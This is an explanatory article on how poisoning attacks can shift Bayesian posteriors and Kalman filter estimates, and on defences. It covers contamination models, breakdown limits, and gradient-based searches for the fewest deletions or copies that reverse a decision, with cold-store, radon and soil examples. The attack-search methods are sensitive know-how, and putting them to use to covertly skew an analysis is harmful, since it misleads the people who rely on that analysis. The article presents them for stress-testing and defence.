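# Defending Bayesian inference and filtering against adversarial data

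## How Bayesian updating works and where an attacker can interfere

Bayesian inference is a statistical method for revising beliefs using data. The analyst (the person or system that runs the inference and acts on its result) starts with a probability distribution over an unknown quantity and combines it with observations using Bayes' rule. This produces a new distribution that gives both an estimate and its uncertainty. Navigation systems use the method to track position, weather services to merge forecasts with measurements, and spam filters to sort mail.

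An analyst who applies Bayes' rule assumes that every observation came from the process the model describes. In many settings, someone has a reason to make that assumption false. An attacker is an agent who adds, alters or deletes data to change what the analyst concludes or does. In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025) call a Bayesian who makes no allowance for such an agent "oblivious". Ordinary Bayesian practice is oblivious in this sense, and simple arithmetic can show the consequences.

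### From twenty readings to a decision

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate $\theta$, the number of degrees by which a cold store's temperature has drifted above its target. Twenty sensor readings of this excess average 5 degrees. The prior, which is the distribution that expresses belief about $\theta$ before any reading, is $N(0, 100)$, a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 10 degrees. This prior is wide enough that the readings almost entirely determine the estimate. The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the readings for each candidate value of $\theta$. Here, the model treats each reading as $\theta$ plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree.

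Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

$$\pi(\theta \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(\theta)\,\exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid \theta)\right)$$

The constant $Z$ scales the product so that it integrates to one. The result is the posterior, the distribution over $\theta$ given the data.

A normal prior and normal readings with known noise give a normal posterior. StatLect's *Conjugate prior*, a page of an online statistics textbook, explains this property in general terms. The posterior's precision, which is one divided by its variance, is the sum of the precisions of the prior and the readings. The prior contributes 1/100 and each of the 20 readings contributes 1, for a total of 20.01, so the posterior standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{20.01}$, or about 0.224. The posterior mean is the sum of the readings divided by the same total, 100/20.01, or very nearly 5.0.

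To forecast a twenty-first reading, the analyst averages the model's predictions over the posterior. The resulting posterior predictive distribution also has a mean of 5.0. Its variance is the noise variance plus the posterior variance of $\theta$, 1 + 0.05, which gives a standard deviation of 1.02. Usually the analyst must also make a decision, such as whether to turn on extra cooling. Suppose each degree of excess spoils one euro's worth of goods an hour, while extra cooling costs 5.20 euros an hour and stops the spoilage. The Bayes action is the option with the highest expected utility under the posterior. Here the analyst leaves the cooling off, because expected spoilage is 5.00 euros an hour, less than the cooling would cost.

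Few realistic models have a posterior that can be written as a formula. The analyst instead either draws a large sample from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk whose long-run distribution is the posterior, or uses a variational approximation, the closest member of some simple family of distributions. The lack of a formula does not hinder an attacker much, because the attacks that Carreau and colleagues built can work from posterior samples alone.

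### Why one reading can move the whole posterior

If one of the twenty readings changes from 5 to 105, the sum rises from 100 to 200 and the posterior mean from 5.0 to 10.0. The posterior standard deviation stays at 0.224 because it depends on the number of readings and the noise variance, not on the readings' values. The 95% interval for $\theta$ therefore shifts from between 4.6 and 5.4 to between 9.6 and 10.4 without getting wider, even though the other nineteen readings still average 5.

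The log-likelihood shows why one false reading can move the posterior mean so far. Up to a constant, a reading $x$ adds $-(x-\theta)^2/2$ to the logarithm of the posterior. Moving $\theta$ from 5 to 10 lowers the total for the nineteen sound readings by 237.5, but raises the term for the false reading from −5,000 to −4,512.5, a gain of 487.5. The net gain is 250, so the data favour 10 over 5 by a likelihood ratio of $e^{250}$. The term for a single reading has no limit, so the mean moves by about a twentieth of whatever the attacker adds, however large. *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (Khribch and Alquier, 2026) states the general result that, when the model is wrong, one corrupted observation can make the posterior concentrate arbitrarily far from the truth.

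An analyst who also estimates the noise level would get some warning. The reading of 105 would raise the estimated standard deviation of the noise from about 1 to about 22, and the interval for $\theta$ would widen from under half a degree to roughly nine degrees on either side. The analyst would no longer be falsely confident, but the estimate would be too imprecise to use.

The same behaviour has a more general description. When no value of $\theta$ makes the model true, the posterior still settles somewhere as data accumulate. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, build on the known result that it settles on the value that minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the process behind the data, with density $g$, to the model, with density $f_\theta$:

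$$d_{KL}(g, f_\theta) = \int g(x)\,\log\frac{g(x)}{f_\theta(x)}\,dx$$

This is the average loss of log-likelihood from using $f_\theta$ in place of $g$. It has no upper limit and becomes very large when data fall where the model puts almost no probability. If one reading in twenty is near 105 and the rest scatter around 5, the closest normal model in this sense is centred on 10. More data does not correct the error. With twenty thousand readings and the same corrupted share, the posterior still centres on the wrong value, now with a standard deviation of 0.007.

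A model that rules out some values is even more fragile. In an example that Khribch and Alquier take from the statistician Lucien Birgé, the model assumes that readings are uniformly distributed between 0 and $\theta$, and all but about two of the readings fall below 0.1. Setting $\theta$ to 0.1 describes the data almost perfectly, but a single reading of 0.8 gives every $\theta$ below 0.8 a likelihood of zero, which stays at zero however many uncorrupted readings follow.

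Other measures of closeness rank the candidates differently. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is about 0.05 between the contaminated readings and the model centred on 5, and about 0.99 between the readings and the model centred on 10. Jewson and colleagues argue that an analyst with a decision to make should care about this distance, since acting on a model within $\epsilon$ of the data loses at most $2\epsilon$ of expected utility if the utilities are bounded by 1. They grant that weighting the tails heavily is justified when losses are unbounded, as in setting odds. Their argument is one reason to use robust updating rules, which replace the log-likelihood with a loss that penalises poorly fitted observations less heavily.

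### The same weakness in a filter

Often the analyst has a stream of measurements of something that changes. A state-space model describes this situation with one equation for the hidden state $\theta_t$ and another for the measurement $y_t$. Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, write the linear case with normal noise as

$$\theta_t = F_t\,\theta_{t-1} + \phi_t, \qquad y_t = H_t\,\theta_t + \varphi_t$$

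where the matrix $F_t$ moves the state forward, $H_t$ turns a state into an expected measurement, and the two noise terms have mean zero and covariances $Q_t$ and $R_t$. A filter is a procedure that updates beliefs about the state as each measurement arrives. For this model the exact posterior is normal at every step, with mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$, and the Kalman filter computes it. The predict step carries the last posterior forward:

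$$\mu_{t|t-1} = F_t\,\mu_{t-1}, \qquad \Sigma_{t|t-1} = F_t\,\Sigma_{t-1}F_t^{\top} + Q_t$$

The update step brings in the new measurement:

$$\Sigma_t = \big(H_t^{\top}R_t^{-1}H_t + \Sigma_{t|t-1}^{-1}\big)^{-1}, \qquad K_t = \Sigma_t H_t^{\top} R_t^{-1}, \qquad \mu_t = \mu_{t|t-1} + K_t\,(y_t - H_t\,\mu_{t|t-1})$$

The term in brackets is the innovation, the measurement minus the filter's prediction of it. The Kalman gain matrix $K_t$ determines how much of the innovation passes into the estimate.

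The cold store with a constant temperature is a special case ($F$, $H$ and $R$ equal to 1, $Q$ equal to 0). Processing the twenty readings one at a time, the filter reaches the same posterior calculated earlier. Its gain falls from 0.99 at the first reading, when the prior is still vague, to 0.05 at the twentieth. If the temperature instead wanders with a variance $Q$ of 0.1 per step, the gain levels off at 0.27. A single reading that is wrong by 100 degrees then shifts the estimate by 27 degrees immediately, and an error of 1.2 degrees remains ten readings later. The filter's stated uncertainty does not change in response to the bad reading, because neither the gain nor the covariance depends on the measured values. Duran-Martin and colleagues attribute this weakness to the normal noise model, which is usually chosen because it makes the computation easy but describes extreme measurements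 badly.

A lasting bias is harder to notice than a spike. Suppose the attacker adds 2 degrees to every measurement from some moment on. The first innovation is 2 degrees too high on average, but the estimate follows the measurements, and after ten measurements it has shifted by 96% of the bias. The next innovation is less than 0.1 degrees too high on average, which the ordinary noise hides.

### Poisoning and evasion

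All these attacks are poisoning attacks, which alter the data the analyst uses to compute the posterior. Evasion attacks instead alter the input on which an already fitted model makes a prediction, and they do not change the posterior.

Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, illustrate evasion with a simulated attack on a spam filter. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as independent evidence, and the spammer added to each spam message one word that is common in legitimate mail. Over 100 random splits of a public email data set, average accuracy fell from 89% to 76% and the share of spam that got through rose from 19% to 50%, though results varied widely between splits. The false alarm rate did not change because the spammer altered only spam. Cleaning the training data would not have helped, since the attack did not touch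 them.

The boundary is less clear in systems that keep learning. A spam filter that retrains on incoming mail adds doctored messages to its own training data. In a Kalman filter, every measurement arrives during operation and directly updates the posterior, so a corrupted measurement counts as poisoning.

### Accidents and attacks

Statisticians worried about bad data long before they worried about attackers. Carreau and colleagues point to Cook's 1977 work, which deleted observations from a regression to find outliers, and to a Bayesian counterpart that Johnson and Geisser developed in 1983 to measure the effect of particular observations on predictions. Broken sensors and typing errors produce readings like 105, and an analyst should expect them. But an attacker deliberately chooses which record to change, in which direction and by how much, to serve a goal.

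A suspected case of sensor tampering came to light in April 2026. On 15 April the recorded temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport suddenly rose higher than anywhere else in Paris. An anonymous user of Polymarket, a betting site, had wagered that the day's high would be 22 degrees Celsius and collected 21,398 dollars, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim reported for CNN, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, that users won bets on two unexpected spikes that month. The national weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint about tampering, and local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. When NPR (2026) covered the story later in April, the authorities were still investigating, and online forum users suspected a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer.

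A check for extreme values would have accepted the reading, because 22 degrees is an ordinary temperature for a spring afternoon in Paris. The jump looked suspicious compared with the record of another sensor in the city.

The cold store is vulnerable to the same sort of attack. If the attacker raises four of the twenty readings by 2 degrees each, the sum grows by 8 and the posterior mean by 0.4, which is 1.8 posterior standard deviations. Expected spoilage rises from 5.00 to 5.40 euros an hour, which is more than the price of cooling, so the Bayes action flips. The four altered readings need not look odd. In a typical sample of this size, the four lowest readings lie between 0.9 and 1.9 degrees below the average. If the attacker picks those, they end up between 0.1 and 1.1 degrees above the old average, and the spread of the data shrinks.

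Accidental errors of the same size do less harm because they partly cancel. Four errors of 2 degrees with random signs typically move the mean by about 0.2, up or down, and all four point upwards only one time in sixteen. The gap between deliberate and accidental errors widens as data accumulate. If the attacker raises 400 of 2,000 readings by 2 degrees, the mean still moves by 0.4, but the posterior standard deviation has fallen to 0.022, so the shift is now 18 standard deviations. Random errors in the same 400 readings would typically move the mean by 0.02. The damage therefore depends on how many records the attacker can tamper with and in what ways, and a formal contamination model specifies both.

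An attacker can also change the decision by only deleting genuine readings. Deleting the four lowest of the twenty raises the posterior mean by about 0.33, again enough to switch the cooling on. In *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026) deleted records from a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 Minnesota homes. A regulator must decide whether to order remedial work on a new home in Lake County. The work costs 2,000, and under the full data the expected health cost of doing nothing is 2,188, so the regulator orders it. Deleting seven homes from the data, all in other counties, lowered that expected cost to 1,976 and reversed the decision. The deletions affected the Lake County estimate because the model pools information across counties, which is also why it estimates well from small local samples. Naveiro and colleagues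 picked a county where the decision was close and gave the attacker full knowledge of the data, the model and the regulator's utilities, so most decisions would take more than seven deletions to overturn, though a real attacker who could choose the target would also look for a close decision.

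## Stating what the attacker is able to do

The attacker in the radon survey could only delete homes from the data, whereas the attacker in the cold store could raise any four readings by 2 degrees. A defence against one may not work against the other. Before choosing a defence, the analyst should therefore write down which data and how many records the attacker can reach, how hard a change is to make, and how much the attacker knows about the data and the model.

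### Reach, cost and knowledge

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, express reach, quantity and price as a single cost function. The cost $c(x,y)$ of turning record $x$ into $y$ is zero if nothing changes and infinite if the attacker cannot make that change. An attacker who sees clean records $x_1,\dots,x_n$ may hand over any $y_1,\dots,y_n$ that satisfy

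$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(x_i,y_i) \le 1$$

If every change has a cost of 10, the attacker can alter a tenth of the records. If changing a time stamp has infinite cost, the attacker can falsify temperatures but not their time stamps. A cost of $|x-y|/\rho$ lets the attacker move every reading, provided the average shift is at most $\rho$.

*Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) covers regression where an attacker can falsify the response (the quantity to be predicted) but not the covariates (the inputs used to predict it). An attacker who can read the covariates is more dangerous, because the false responses can depend on them.

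An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the form of the model and the data, grey-box if the attacker knows part of this, and black-box if the attacker knows neither. Keeping the prior secret may give little protection. When Carreau and colleagues attacked a regression on Boston house prices under two different priors, the attack chose similar records to delete and copy each time. With ample data, an attacker who knows only the likelihood can assume some prior and still do well.

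### Five contamination models

In Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber, each observation comes independently from the mixture

$$(1-\epsilon)\,P_\theta + \epsilon\,Q$$

where $P_\theta$ is the analyst's model and $Q$ is any distribution the attacker likes. Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, give the example of an election poll in which some respondents hide their true opinion. The number of false observations is random. In a sample of 20 with $\epsilon = 0.1$, two are false on average, but about 4% of samples contain five or more. There is even a tiny chance that half are false, which is why guarantees for this model usually hold with high probability rather than on average.

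An oblivious adversary chooses which positions to corrupt without seeing the data. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) defines a version in which the attacker also fixes the false values in advance, but can coordinate them. Rigged election results fit this description if the organisers pick the constituencies and agree on the figures before the vote. For time series, *RobustLDS* (Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi, 2026) allows a stronger attacker, whose choice of time steps must be independent of the data but whose false values may depend on the clean measurements. An intruder who took over a few sensors last year and now watches the others has this power.

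Under strong contamination, the attacker inspects the whole sample and then replaces up to $\epsilon n$ observations with any values it chooses. An insider with write access to a database can do this, as could the cold-store attacker who picked out the four lowest of twenty readings ($\epsilon = 0.2$).

Wasserstein contamination takes its name from a distance that measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The attacker may shift every reading, but only slightly:

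$$\left(\mathbb{E}\,|x_i' - x_i|^2\right)^{1/2} \le \rho$$

where $x_i$ is the clean reading and $x_i'$ the one the analyst receives. Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, mention hospitals whose imaging techniques differ, so that every tissue image from one hospital is a little off. A sensor that someone has deliberately miscalibrated has the same effect.

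The last model restricts the attacker to deleting and copying genuine records. Carreau and colleagues give record $i$ a whole-number weight $w_i$, which is 0 after deletion, 1 if the record is untouched and 2 or more if the attacker has copied it. The posterior becomes

$$\pi_w(\theta \mid x) \propto \pi(\theta)\,\exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log p(x_i \mid \theta)\right), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i - 1| \le B, \quad w_i \le L$$

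The budget $B$ limits the total number of deletions and copies, and $L$ limits how often any one record may appear. A data supplier who quietly leaves out inconvenient cases is an attacker of this kind. A small budget can be enough to reverse a study's conclusion, as twenty changes did in a Mexican microcredit trial with 16,560 records.

### Whether it helps to hide the data

Blanc and Valiant prove that keeping the data secret from an attacker usually adds little protection. They compare an attacker who sees the sample with an oblivious one, who must commit beforehand to a rule for altering values, such as "replace readings below 4 degrees". If a method withstands the oblivious attacker with $n$ observations, it also withstands the attacker who sees the sample, provided the analyst collects a larger sample and runs the method on a random part of it. In their bound, the larger sample grows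 as $n^4$. A method that needs 100 observations could therefore require something like 100 million, so few analysts could apply the result directly.

The benefit of secrecy also depends on the task. For estimating the mean of a normal distribution, Canonne and colleagues note that the analyst needs the same order of data whether or not the attacker sees the sample. For testing whether a mean in many dimensions is zero, they prove that an attacker who sees the sample can force the analyst to collect strictly more data than one who does not, though their evidence suggests that this gap disappears for tests that run in reasonable time. In a stream, an attacker who can choose which time steps to corrupt may corrupt a long unbroken run of them, and no filter can then guarantee an accurate estimate of a state that changes during the run.

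### Why half the data is the limit

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of false data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far. For the posterior mean in the cold store, it is one reading in twenty. The median's breakdown point is much higher, but no estimator can have a breakdown point above one half if adding $c$ to every reading adds $c$ to the estimate.

Oja (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, compares two false versions of the twenty readings. Version A adds 1,000 degrees to the first ten readings, and version B subtracts 1,000 degrees from the last ten. Every reading in A is then 1,000 degrees higher than in B, so the two estimates differ by exactly 1,000 degrees. At least one of them must therefore be 500 degrees or more from the original estimate, although each version alters only half the readings. The same argument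 works for any number in place of 1,000. *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) proves a general theorem of which this result is a special case.

The limit does not apply to an estimator that ignores the data, such as a constant, which Oja points out never breaks down. A prior that confines $\theta$ to an interval has a similar effect because the posterior must stay in that interval, but the attacker can still do as much damage within it as the rule allows. Regression offers a more useful exception. According to *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025), an analyst can recover the true coefficients even when most responses are false, if the attacker corrupted them obliviously, meaning without seeing the covariates, because such errors cannot consistently favour a wrong slope.

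### The error that more data cannot remove

Below one half, the attacker can no longer push a good estimator arbitrarily far, but some error remains at any sample size. Suppose the clean readings are normal with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $\epsilon$ is false. Under Huber contamination, the attacker does most harm to the median by placing every false reading on the same side, say above it. Half of all readings must lie below the median $m$, and all of those are genuine, so

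$$(1-\epsilon)\,\Phi\left(\frac{m-\theta}{\sigma}\right) = \frac12, \qquad m - \theta = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\epsilon)}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ the shift is $\Phi^{-1}(0.556)$, or 0.14 noise standard deviations. The sample size does not appear in the formula. Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, call this quantity the maximum bias, and credit Huber's 1964 paper with showing that the median minimises it among estimators that follow the data.

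A cleverer method cannot do better, because the attacker can make two different means produce identical data. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be normal densities whose means are 0.28 standard deviations apart. Their total variation distance is $2\Phi(0.14) - 1$, or 0.11. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) uses the fact that an attacker can disguise two models as each other if this distance is at most $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, which is also 0.11. The disguise is the density

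$$(1-\epsilon)\,\max(f_1, f_2)$$

The area under the larger of the two curves at each point is 1 plus their total variation distance, or $1/(1-\epsilon)$, so multiplying that maximum by $1-\epsilon$ gives a proper density. Whichever mean is true, the attacker can fill the gap between the genuine readings and this density with false ones. The analyst sees the same distribution in both cases, so any single estimate must be wrong by at least 0.14 standard deviations in one of them. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, use this construction to show that some error remains even with unlimited data. Most of the false readings lie within two standard deviations of the centre, where genuine readings are also common, so a search for outliers would not find them.

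An ordinary 95% credible interval takes no account of this error. With a vague prior, it extends $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ on either side of its centre, which is less than 0.14 standard deviations once there are more than about 200 observations. The attacker can then move the interval so far that it typically misses the true mean, even if the analyst centres it on the median. With 2,000 observations, the interval extends only 0.044 standard deviations each way, while the true mean may be 0.14 away. At 1% contamination the bias is only 0.013 standard deviations, but the same problem appears at around 24,000 observations. A valid interval has to add the maximum bias on each side, so it never shrinks to a point.

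The error is larger under strong contamination because the attacker also chooses which genuine readings to remove. If the attacker replaces a tenth of the sample, all from below the median, with values above it, the median moves to the point where $\Phi$ equals 0.6, a shift of 0.25 standard deviations. In the cold store, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree, a large sample with a true excess of 5.0 degrees would give a median of up to 5.14 under Huber contamination and up to 5.25 under strong contamination. Cooling is the better choice above 5.20 degrees, so only the stronger attacker can change the decision.

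The error grows quickly as the corrupted share $\epsilon$ approaches one half. Under Huber contamination, the median can be off by 0.97 standard deviations at 40% and by 2.06 at 49%. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) proves that, for shares between one fifth and one half, the median's error is with high probability at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\log(e/(1-2\epsilon))}$.

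Errors can add up when the analyst estimates many quantities at once. If the analyst takes the median of each of 100 components separately, the attacker can shift every one by 0.14, which moves the whole estimate a Euclidean distance of 1.4. Diakonikolas and Kane survey fast methods whose error does not grow with the number of components. They also show that the unavoidable error depends on what the analyst can assume about the clean data. If the analyst knows only that the standard deviation is at most $\sigma$, this error is of order $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$ rather than $\sigma\epsilon$.

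### Matching defences to threats

Small shifts to every reading call for a different response. Chao and Dobriban prove that under Wasserstein contamination the sample mean is exactly optimal, with a worst-case mean squared error of $(\rho + \sigma/\sqrt{n})^2$. If every thermometer reads 0.3 degrees too high, the median is too high by the same amount, and discarding outliers does not correct it. With $\rho = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 1$ degree, the worst-case root mean squared error of the mean is 0.52 degrees for 20 readings and still 0.32 for 2,000.

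Conversely, a method built for small shifts can fail badly against a few large ones. Jacobs, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport*, consider an analyst who picks the normal model closest to the data in Wasserstein distance. If a share $\epsilon$ of the data comes from a second normal distribution, the fitted mean is the weighted average of the two means, so an attacker who controls the second distribution can move it anywhere. Pittas and Pensia (2024), however, prove in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* that a standard family of outlier-resistant algorithms for estimating a mean still works when every point has also shifted slightly, with an unavoidable extra error of order $\rho$.

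Many Bayesian robustness results show that the posterior influence function, which measures how one corrupted observation changes the posterior, stays bounded. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara, 2026) points out that this covers only a vanishingly small share of false data. The paper's method allows any fixed share below one half under Huber contamination. However, its bias is guaranteed to be small only if the false data rarely fall where genuine data are common, and an attacker who knows this will put false data there.

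| Threat | Defences designed for it | Defences that do not address it |
|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination, or false values at positions fixed in advance | Medians and trimmed means; generalised posteriors with a loss that limits each record's pull; robust filters for streams | Collecting more data of the same kind |
| Strong contamination | Estimators with a proven error bound for a replaced share $\epsilon$; comparison with trusted records | Checks for extreme values; guarantees that cover only one bad record |
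| False measurements at time steps the attacker picks | An independent second sensor; tighter control of access | Filters whose guarantees require blindly chosen time steps |
| Small shifts to every reading | Calibration against a trusted instrument; an allowance for $\rho$ in the stated uncertainty | Medians, trimming and outlier removal |
| Deletion and replication | Record counts and access logs; tests of how few deletions would reverse the conclusion | Outlier removal, since every record is genuine; removal of duplicates, which does not stop deletion |
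| Altered inputs to a fitted model (evasion) | A model of how the attacker changes inputs | Cleaning or reweighting the training data |

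## Measuring how far altered data can move a posterior

An analyst who worries about deleted or copied records can stress-test their own data by finding the smallest number of deletions or copies that would reverse a conclusion. The analyst can then compare that number with how many records an outsider could plausibly tamper with.

### Choosing a target

The test works with the weighted posterior $\pi_w$, in which the weight $w_i$ is 0 for a deleted record and 2 for a duplicated one. In a posterior attraction attack, the attacker picks a target distribution $\pi_A$ and looks for the weights that bring $\pi_w$ closest to it. Carreau and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

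$$\min_{w}\; d_{KL}(\pi_A, \pi_w)$$

where the minimum is over all weights that the attacker's budget allows. A typical target is the clean posterior with the mean of one regression coefficient moved to zero. The derivative of the divergence with respect to $w_i$ is the average log-likelihood of record $i$ under $\pi_w$ minus its average under $\pi_A$. A search that follows this derivative downhill removes records that fit the current posterior better than the target, and copies records that fit the target better.

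Few attackers care about the whole posterior. Naveiro and colleagues replace the divergence with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that the attacker can restrict to chosen features of the two distributions. If the only feature is the posterior mean of a quantity $h(\theta)$, and the attacker wants it to equal $m$, the objective is $(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[h] - m)^2$.

The same scheme applies to a decision between two actions if we let $h$ be the utility of the action the attacker dislikes minus the utility of the one the attacker wants. The Bayes action switches to the one the attacker wants when the posterior mean of $h$ falls below zero. In the cold store, an attacker who wants the cooling switched on has $h(\theta) = 5.20 - \theta$, and its posterior mean on the clean data is 0.20 euros an hour.

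### Why posterior samples are enough

The search needs to know how much the mean of $h$ changes when one weight changes. Write $\ell_i(\theta) = \log p(x_i \mid \theta)$ for the log-likelihood of record $i$. The logarithm of the weighted posterior is then

$$\log \pi_w(\theta \mid x) = \log \pi(\theta) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\ell_j(\theta) - \log Z(w)$$

Differentiating with respect to $w_i$ leaves $\ell_i(\theta)$ minus the derivative of $\log Z(w)$. Since $Z(w)$ is the integral of the prior times the weighted likelihood, that derivative equals the posterior mean of $\ell_i$. The density itself therefore changes at the rate $\pi_w(\theta \mid x)\,(\ell_i(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[\ell_i])$. Multiplying by $h(\theta)$ and integrating gives

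$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[h] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[h\,\ell_i] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[h]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[\ell_i] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_w}(h, \ell_i)$$

A record pulls $h$ upwards if the parameter values that make $h$ large also make that record likely. To estimate the covariance for each record, the analyst evaluates $h$ and the record's log-likelihood at a set of posterior draws and takes the sample covariance of the two. An analyst who fitted the model by Markov chain Monte Carlo already has these draws. The estimates can be noisy, and Naveiro and colleagues used 2,000 draws for each one in their simulations.

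For the mean temperature excess in the cold store, the covariance is $(x_i - \mu)/20.01$, where $\mu$ is the posterior mean. A reading 1.87 degrees below the average, typical for the lowest of twenty, has an influence of −0.093. Deleting it lowers its weight by 1, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.093, and the exact rise is 0.098. The error grows with the number of deletions. Deleting the four lowest readings raises the mean by 0.33, but the formula predicts 0.27. Switching the cooling on takes at least three deletions.

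### Ranking once or searching step by step

There are about $5 \times 10^{24}$ ways to delete 20 records from 152, far too many to try. Broderick, Giordano and Meager proposed a shortcut for estimators that solve a set of equations, to check whether a finding would generalise beyond its sample. They compute each record's influence once on the full data, rank the records and add up the top scores. Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal*, extended the method to Bayesian models fitted by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The one-shot attack that Naveiro and colleagues tested uses essentially the same ranking when the deletions target one posterior mean.

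The ranking takes almost no computation once the model is fitted, but it is based on the posterior given all the records. Suppose an analyst fits a line through the origin, with a flat prior on the slope and a noise standard deviation of 1. Twenty records at $x = 1$ have $y$ values that average 0, and two identical records lie at $x = 10$, $y = 10$. The two distant records largely determine the slope, which is 200/220, or 0.91. Each has an influence of only 0.041, because the line already passes close to it. The one-shot method therefore predicts that deleting both would lower the slope by 0.08, but the slope would fall to 0. The prediction is too small because either record alone keeps the line close to the other. Deleting the first more than triples the influence of the second, to 0.139.

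Iterative methods avoid this by recomputing the covariances as the posterior moves. One kind deletes or copies a single record, samples the new posterior, and repeats. Another, which Naveiro and colleagues call a rounded relaxation, lets the weights take fractional values, adjusts all of them a little at each step, and rounds them to whole numbers at the end. Both need fresh posterior draws at every step, and generating these is the slowest part. Starting each sampling run where the last one ended saves time.

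Naveiro and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated regression with 200 records and two strongly correlated predictors. The attacker wanted to move the first coefficient from about 2 to 0. With a deliberately large budget of 100 changes, the iterative methods reached that target, while the one-shot method levelled off well short of it. The second coefficient rose from −0.8 to about 0.7. When predictors are correlated, one coefficient can fall while the other rises without much loss of fit, so the attack is easier if the second coefficient is free to move. When the attacker instead targeted a full posterior that kept the second coefficient's mean in place, the first coefficient fell only to about 0.5.

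A one-shot attack can still look strong by some measures. When Carreau and colleagues attacked a spam classifier, the one-shot method moved the coefficient of the chosen word further than the iterative methods did, but left the posterior as a whole further from the target. An analyst can sensibly start by deleting the top-ranked records and refitting the model, then run an iterative search only if the conclusion doesn't reverse.

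### What a few changes can do to a finding

The twenty changes that overturned the Mexican microcredit study amounted to 0.12% of the data. The trial randomly gave some businesses access to small loans, and Carreau and colleagues modelled the effect on profits. On the clean data, the effect had a posterior mean of −4.71 and an interval that included zero. The attack moved the mean to 6.28, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 12.43. It also reduced the posterior standard deviation from 6.02 to 3.22, so a policymaker would have been more confident in the wrong answer.

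The attack moved the effect by 1.8 times the original posterior standard deviation, which was possible because the trial data contain extreme values. Deleting a single outlier in the treated group markedly raises the estimated effect. If profits had followed a normal distribution, removing the 20 records most helpful to the attack would have moved the effect by about half the original posterior standard deviation.

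Noise has a similar effect in simulated data. Carreau and colleagues let an attacker make ten changes to a regression dataset with 100 records and a true slope of 0.3. When the records lay close to the line, the attack had almost no effect. With a noise standard deviation of 1, it lowered the average posterior slope to about 0.05. Noisy data give the attacker a wider choice of records to remove or copy.

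An informative prior offers some protection. In the Boston house-price data, 30 changes to a set of 404 records reduced the coefficient for the number of rooms from about 3.2 to between 0.4 and 0.8 under two weak priors. Under a prior centred on 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same kind of attack left the coefficient between 1.4 and 1.6. That prior happened to be close to the clean estimate, and an equally narrow prior centred on a wrong value would limit the effect of genuine data just as much.

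Naveiro and colleagues tested a harder model on 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. It predicted the logarithm of the zinc concentration from distance to the river, elevation, organic matter, an indicator for sites that flood every year or two, and a smooth spatial effect that lets neighbouring sites resemble each other. On the clean data, the flooding effect was 0.42, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.66. A regulator might use such a finding to restrict building on flood-prone land, so a developer would have a reason to hide it.

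Deleting 20 samples, 13% of the data, moved the effect to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30. These figures come from one of the most effective runs that deleted 20 samples, though the two rounded-relaxation methods also brought the effect close to zero on average. Changing one record at a time took 30 deletions to reach the target, and the one-shot method did not reach it even with 40.

The deleted sites would have been hard to guess. They were spread along the river and included both frequently and rarely flooded places. Naveiro and colleagues also scored each site by how strongly its zinc level, taken alone, supported a flooding effect. Only 8 of the 20 deleted sites were among the 20 with the highest scores. Deleting those top 20 instead lowered the posterior median only to 0.27, and the interval stayed above zero. An analyst who tested only the removal of the highest-scoring sites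 would have judged this finding much more robust than it was.

### How deletions in other counties changed the radon decision

The seven homes deleted from the radon survey, all outside Lake County, affected the decision there through the way the model pools information across counties. The model gives county $j$ its own average log-radon level for basements:

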